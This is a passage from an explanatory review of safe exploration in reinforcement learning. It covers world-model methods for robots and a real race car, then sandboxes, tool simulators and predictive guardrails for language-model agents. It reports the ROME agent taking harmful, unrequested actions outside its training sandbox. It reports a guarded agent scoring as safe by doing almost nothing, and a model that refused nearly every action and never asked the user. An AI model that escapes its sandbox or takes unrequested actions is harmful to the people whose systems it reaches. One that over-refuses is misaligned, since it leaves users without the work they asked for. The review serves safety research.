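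Unlike ActSafe, SBSRL maximises reward from the start, and it explores by requiring each policy to pass through a minimum amount of uncertainty. If the most rewarding safe policy already does so, the agent runs it. When no safe policy meets this minimum, little is left to learn safely and exploration ends. On the pendulum, SBSRL found a good policy sooner than ActSafe did with three or five episodes of pure exploration.

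### From Gaussian processes to neural networks

The computation for a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of data points, so Gaussian processes suit small tasks, such as controlling a pendulum, better than large ones, such as controlling a robot with a camera. For larger tasks, all three methods instead use an ensemble, a group of neural networks that learn from the same data, and treat disagreement between the networks as uncertainty. Vignola and colleagues call their version an "empirical heuristic" that the theorems do not cover. The proofs for ActSafe and SOOPER could in principle cover other calibrated models, but nobody has shown that these ensembles are calibrated.

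The evidence for the larger versions therefore comes from experiments, in which As and colleagues tested ActSafe on Safety Gym tasks with camera images. They consider it impractical to ensure safety with an untrained network, so they gave every method 200,000 steps of practice with no penalty for unsafe behaviour. This was less than 5% of the data, but still 200 full episodes. Afterwards, ActSafe had far fewer violations than the other methods, but still some, and earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA, an earlier method with a world model. In three harder tasks, where the agent earned a reward only on reaching its goal, ActSafe broke the safety limit once.

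Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, including a walking humanoid. They trained the cautious policy with SPiDR, then changed the physics and let SOOPER learn in the new setting. Its average cost stayed within the limit throughout learning in all five tasks, and no other method that stayed within the limit did clearly better. Vignola and colleagues ran SBSRL with only five networks on five simulated tasks of their own. SBSRL met the cost limit in every episode and earned more reward than SOOPER.

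Both groups also let an agent learn on a real remote-controlled race car. The agent chose an action 60 times per second and had to reach a goal without hitting tyres. SOOPER began with a policy from a simulator, roughly doubled its reward, and kept its cost within the limit throughout. SBSRL began with 25,000 recorded time steps and then learned for 75 episodes, in three separate runs. It also improved its reward and stayed within the limit. A version that averaged the networks' cost predictions had higher costs.

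These are the strongest results for the idea because the violations happened on a real car, though they were mild. SBSRL's cost measured the energy lost in collisions, and its limit of 15 allowed light contact with the tyres. Even if none of the 225 episodes across the three runs had ended in a serious crash, the rate of such crashes could still have been about 1.3% per episode, which would be far too high for a car with passengers.

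### Safe at the end, costly on the way

Other researchers use world models to get safer final policies without trying to guarantee safety during learning. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) trains a model that compresses camera images into a short description and predicts how that description will change. Before each step, one version of the agent uses the model to simulate many sequences of actions and discards those whose predicted safety cost is too high. If enough sequences remain, it looks for the highest reward. Otherwise, it looks for the lowest cost. A faster version skips this search and trains a policy in the model with a Lagrange multiplier.

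After 2 million steps on five tasks with camera images, the faster version earned about as much reward as LAMBDA with 94.3% less cost. Huang and colleagues found that how well the agent reduced costs depended heavily on the world model's design, presumably because the model has to predict the details that matter for safety.

Latyshev and colleagues' method, SPOWL, chooses at each step between a plan made in the learned model and the action of a separately trained safe policy. It uses the plan only if the plan's predicted reward is at least as high as the safe action's and its predicted cost is no higher. The plans look three steps ahead, but they supplied over 60% of the actions.

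Latyshev and colleagues also report the cost rate during training, which can't be seen from the final policies. The table gives results for two robots that had to reach goals. The last column multiplies the cost rate by the 5 million training steps. TD-MPC2 is a planner that ignores safety.

| Robot | Method | Final reward | Final cost per episode | Total cost in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | TD-MPC2 | 27.5 | 52.3 | 257,500 |
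| Simple | SafeDreamer | 12.0 | 10.3 | 80,000 |
| Simple | SPOWL | 26.9 | 1.5 | 66,500 |
| Four-legged | TD-MPC2 | 27.9 | 72.6 | 329,500 |
| Four-legged | SafeDreamer | 1.1 | 0 | 130,000 |
| Four-legged | SPOWL | 19.0 | 0.3 | 143,000 |

SPOWL's final policy for the four-legged robot had almost no violations, but during training the agent incurred 43% as much safety cost as the planner that ignored safety. Latyshev and colleagues acknowledge that violations may occur early in training and call this the main remaining problem. Their comparison probably understates SafeDreamer's performance, because they tested it with sensor readings instead of images. In its own paper, SafeDreamer matched the reward of an unconstrained method on two image tasks with almost no safety cost.

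### Where the first safe policy comes from

A learned model can improve a safe policy, but it can't supply the first one. Vignola and colleagues write that safety is "generally ill-posed" without prior knowledge of the system, because no policy can then be certified as safe. The "Heaven or Hell" problem leads to the same conclusion.

The prior knowledge in these experiments often came from a simulator. For example, SOOPER's cautious policy for the race car was trained in one. Wendl and colleagues repeated the experiment with a policy trained only on recorded data from the real car, and this also worked, but they had collected those data with the simulator-trained policy.

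In other experiments, the risk came before the researchers began counting violations. ActSafe's 200,000 practice steps carried no penalty for unsafe behaviour. In the simulated tests of SBSRL, the recorded data came from a policy that could be unsafe. An agent that never breaks its limit after such a start has learned safely only if someone could collect the initial data safely. Vignola and colleagues had a safe policy for collecting the real car's data.

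Calibration is harder to check than the safety of one policy. Engineers can compare a model's predictions with new data, but only in situations the agent has already been in. Five networks trained only on data from a dry floor may agree on how much grip a wet floor gives and all be wrong. Their agreement looks like certainty, so neither SOOPER's penalty nor SBSRL's requirement of safety in every model protects the agent. SPiDR has the same weakness when its simulated worlds share a fault. Real experience does at least correct a learned model, but that experience may include a crash.

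Still, these methods require much less from the simulator. If an agent must use its simulated policy unchanged, an inaccurate simulator leaves it with a permanently cautious policy. SOOPER needs only one safe policy from the simulator, even a very cautious one, and can then improve on it with real data. Wendl and colleagues tried three cautious policies, trained for different gaps between simulation and reality, and SOOPER learned to perform well from each without breaking the limit. This does not work if the gap is so wide that no policy from the simulator can be trusted.

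The approach may be most useful where simulators are poor but people already have a safe routine and good records of it, as in some medical treatments. But a patient can't be returned to the starting state after each episode, as a race car can, and Wendl et al. and Vignola et al. both leave learning without resets as an open problem. Both also limit only the expected total cost, which would allow serious harm to one patient as long as the average stayed low.

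## Can a sandbox contain the exploration of a language-model agent?

A simulated robot can't damage a real bridge, because nothing in the simulator connects to one. We can be less sure that a trial is harmless when the agent runs on a large language model and acts by writing commands, clicking on web pages and calling tools such as an email program. The command that deletes a folder looks the same whether the folder is a disposable copy or a company's only copy, so the trial is harmless only if the program that receives the command can do no damage.

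A simulator imitates the consequences of an action. For example, a language model can read a command that deletes a folder and write what the computer would have displayed, although no folder exists. A sandbox runs the command on real software that its developers have cut off from the rest of the world, so the command actually deletes a folder, but only a copy.

A simulator only produces text, so it can be wrong about what a command would do without deleting anything. A sandbox gives accurate results for the software inside it, but it is safe only if the agent's actions there can't affect anything outside.

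### What makes a trial harmless

A sandbox needs isolation, so that programs inside it can't reach machines or files outside it. It also needs resets, so that damage from one trial doesn't carry over into the next. The agent must also have no live accounts. If it has the password to a real mailbox and emails a customer, resetting the sandbox won't unsend the email.

A simulator easily meets these conditions as long as it answers every call itself. But if its developers forward some calls to a real service for realism, those calls have real effects.

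*Let It Flow* (2025) describes the sandboxes used to train ROME, an open-source agent for programming and similar work. Each task runs in its own sandbox, which has its own limits on network access and can be reset to its default state. ROME's developers nevertheless report that, during reinforcement learning, the agent took harmful, unrequested actions outside its intended sandbox.

One project can't show how common such events are, but even a low rate matters when training is long, because each repetition of a bad action in a sandbox with a small leak adds to the risk. If one run in 100,000 had an effect outside the sandbox, a million runs would include ten such runs on average.

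Isolation also limits what an agent can learn, because a sandboxed agent gets no replies to emails it sends to people outside. Developers often use a simulator to supply the missing responses. In some of ROME's training tasks, for instance, language models played the users.

### Tools that only appear to work

ToolEmu (2023), an early project of this kind, used a language model to imitate an agent's tools so that researchers could look for risky behaviour without giving the agent real tools.

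*Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated tools to correct an agent's plan before the agent acts. The simulator checks that each tool exists and that the agent's inputs are valid, writes a response consistent with the earlier calls, and checks whether the task is complete. An agent that books a flight for the wrong day in the simulator can find the mistake before paying for a real ticket. Zhang and colleagues point out that correcting a plan with real tools can be expensive and have unsafe side effects.

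Real tools also fail in ways that a simplified simulation omits, such as when two servers offer tools with the same name. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) finds that the sim-to-real gap for tool-using agents is large and uneven.

### Imagining a click before making it

Web agents especially need simulated trials. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, note that many actions on a site like Amazon, such as submitting an order, are hard or impossible to undo. A tree search that tries actions on the site itself has to return to an earlier state after each attempt. In a sandbox, it can do this by resetting the site and repeating its earlier steps, but it can't reset a live website.

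Their agent, WebDreamer, predicts the results instead. It lists several possible actions and discards the irrelevant ones. For each remaining action, a language model describes how the page would change. A language model then scores the predicted result as 1 if it completes the task, 0.5 if it is on track and 0 if it is wrong. WebDreamer averages several scores for each action, takes the highest-scoring action on the real page and repeats the process.

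The table shows the percentage of tasks that each agent completed, with GPT-4o as WebDreamer's simulator. The reactive agent chooses actions without looking ahead.

| Agent | Sandbox sites (VisualWebArena) | Live sites (Online-Mind2Web) | Live sites (Mind2Web-Live) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | 17.6 | 26.0 | 20.2 |
| Tree search | 26.2 | not feasible | not feasible |
| WebDreamer | 23.6 | 37.0 | 25.0 |

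In the sandbox, WebDreamer did slightly worse than tree search but took three to four minutes per task instead of 12 to 16. The live tests were small, and on Mind2Web-Live the improvement was about five tasks out of 104.

The gains shrank when the agent looked further ahead, to two or three imagined steps, because the language model proposed clicking on things that the imagined page did not contain. After a few such steps, every plan looked reasonable.

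Gu and colleagues also trained a smaller simulator, Dreamer-7B, which did nearly as well as GPT-4o on the live sites. They collected its training data, more than 3.1 million interactions, with a program that clicked and typed at random on web pages. The simulator lets an agent avoid real trials, but training it required these real actions, most of which were presumably harmless.

### Does looking ahead make an agent safer?

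WebDreamer's scores measure progress on the task, not harm. *SafePred* (2026) criticizes earlier work on web agents for this and proposes a guardrail that predicts risks. *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026) likewise has its agent simulate the risks of an action before taking it. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes several versions of this approach, and in the simplest, the agent acts only if the prediction indicates success.

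*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such predictions help. Four language models worked on digital office tasks and simulated household tasks under three conditions: no predictions, predictions they could ask for as advice, or a guard that blocked any action with a bad prediction. The table compares the results with no predictions and with the guard. The office score, out of 100, measures how well the agent respected limits on tools, data and information. The household figure is the percentage of tasks that the agent verifiably completed safely.

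| Model | Office, no prediction | Office, blocking | Household, no prediction | Household, blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 85.1 | 23.0 | 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 72.2 | 20.4 | 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 74.5 | 28.3 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 78.3 | 27.5 | 26.0 |

Blocking improved every office score but helped only one model with the household tasks. It also required about six times as much text processing per office task. Optional advice raised two of the office scores and lowered the other two. In the household tasks, GPT-5.6-Terra never requested it.

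Some of the improvement had little to do with foresight. When Zhao and colleagues inverted the predictions given to Qwen3.5-27B, its office safety score rose to 90.1, but its task completion fell from 82.4 to 13.7. An agent can avoid breaking most rules by doing almost nothing, as the Manhattan test of CC-POMCP also showed.

They also ran each proposed action in a separate sandbox first, instead of predicting its outcome. The safety score was 84.7, about the same as with predictions, and violations still occurred later in the task. Testing one action can't show what the agent will do next. The water-tank shield had to check several steps ahead for a similar reason.

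A correct prediction can also omit the fact that matters. *Beyond Plausible Prediction* (Hu, Cristea and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent about to install a software update. The prediction that the installation will succeed is true, but it omits that the update comes from an unverified source. In the study, people judged 86.1% of 3,000 predicted web outcomes plausible.

Hu and colleagues also tested whether models could tell when to act, when to ask the user and when to refuse. One model approved only 0.08% of the unsafe actions, but it refused almost everything and never asked when it should have, so it would be a poor basis for an agent that relies on human help.

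### Training on invented experience

An agent can also train in a simulator instead of the real environment. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* that training on real websites is risky because some actions, such as deleting an item, cannot be undone and most sites cannot be reliably reset.

In DreamGym, the agent acts and a language model writes what happens next and whether the task has succeeded. The model receives the history of the run and examples of similar past experiences to keep its answers consistent. It also creates new tasks by varying those the agent completes only some of the time, since the agent learns the most from these.

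The table shows success rates for one of the agents, based on Llama-3.1-8B, after three ways of training it with the same learning algorithm. A step is a single action, and a run often has about ten steps.

| Training | Steps in the original environment | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original environment | 80,000 | 65.0% | 70.9% | 6.1% |
| DreamGym only | 0 | 63.9% | 66.3% | 9.1% |
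| DreamGym, then original | 5,000 | 75.0% | 75.9% | 9.7% |

On WebShop, a shopping task, training in DreamGym alone nearly matched training with 80,000 steps in the original environment. Adding 5,000 original steps to the DreamGym training gave better results than the 80,000 steps did. Fewer original steps mean fewer chances to do damage, but Chen and colleagues did not measure harm or set a limit on it. The zero in the table also leaves out the recorded interactions that had to be collected beforehand to train DreamGym's model of how the environments behave.

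Their explanation is that training data must be varied and informative but need not be perfectly realistic. A later simulator, *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), supports this. It uses language models to imitate seven kinds of environment, including terminals, phones and search engines. Agents trained with its simulated search engine scored 50.3%, compared with 45.6% for agents trained with a live one. The simulator could be instructed to make searches harder, for example by returning partial results that forced the agent to keep looking.

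The larger of the two models nevertheless scored only 58.7 out of 100 overall for how closely its responses matched real ones, the highest of any model tested, and 37.8 on search. An inaccurate simulator can evidently teach useful search habits, but it is less clear whether it can teach an agent which actions are dangerous, because that depends on predicting particular consequences correctly.

### How often the imitation is wrong

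*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measured these errors for seven leading language models. Each model received a system's current data, a tool's code and a request to use the tool. It had to predict the tool's reply and every resulting change to the data. Liu and colleagues ran the tool to get the correct answer.

The models predicted the final state correctly at least 99% of the time when the data did not change. When something did change, they predicted the whole state correctly in only 10% to 23% of cases, or 19% to 25% with reasoning switched on. In a larger set of tests, accuracy was 53% to 81% for a single change and 1% to 6% for five changes.

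Exact matching is a harsh standard because some answers included the time the tool ran, which no model could have known. That kind of error would rarely matter, but four models made a more serious one and rejected valid wildlife records for breaking rules that the tool's code did not contain.

The most worrying errors for safety are those the agent can't see. When an action made three or more changes, four of the models still gave the correct reply in 50% to 64% of the cases where they predicted the data wrongly. When an action made five or more changes, many models predicted none. An agent that practised on such a simulator could wipe a set of records, read a normal reply and conclude that the action was harmless.

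Training a simulator for one environment can make it much more accurate. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on recorded interactions. One model predicted the exact next observation 99.9% of the time in ALFWorld, a text world of household tasks, but only 79% of the time in WebShop and 49% for a broad collection of tools.

They also had agents carry out tasks inside this simulator and then replayed the same actions in the original environment. In ALFWorld, the replayed actions succeeded 59% of the time, almost as often as when the agents worked there directly (62%). In WebShop, the success rate fell from 30% to 20%. Search results vary too much for a simulator to predict reliably, so a plan may depend on a product that WebShop doesn't list.

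If developers can run a tool's code, a sandbox avoids these errors. It can also reveal how inaccurate a simulator is, as it did for Liu and colleagues. Developers can't put a bank's payment system or a stranger's website in a sandbox, so an agent can practise only on an imitation, which nobody can fully check without real trials. It would be sensible for a person to approve the agent's first actions on the real system.
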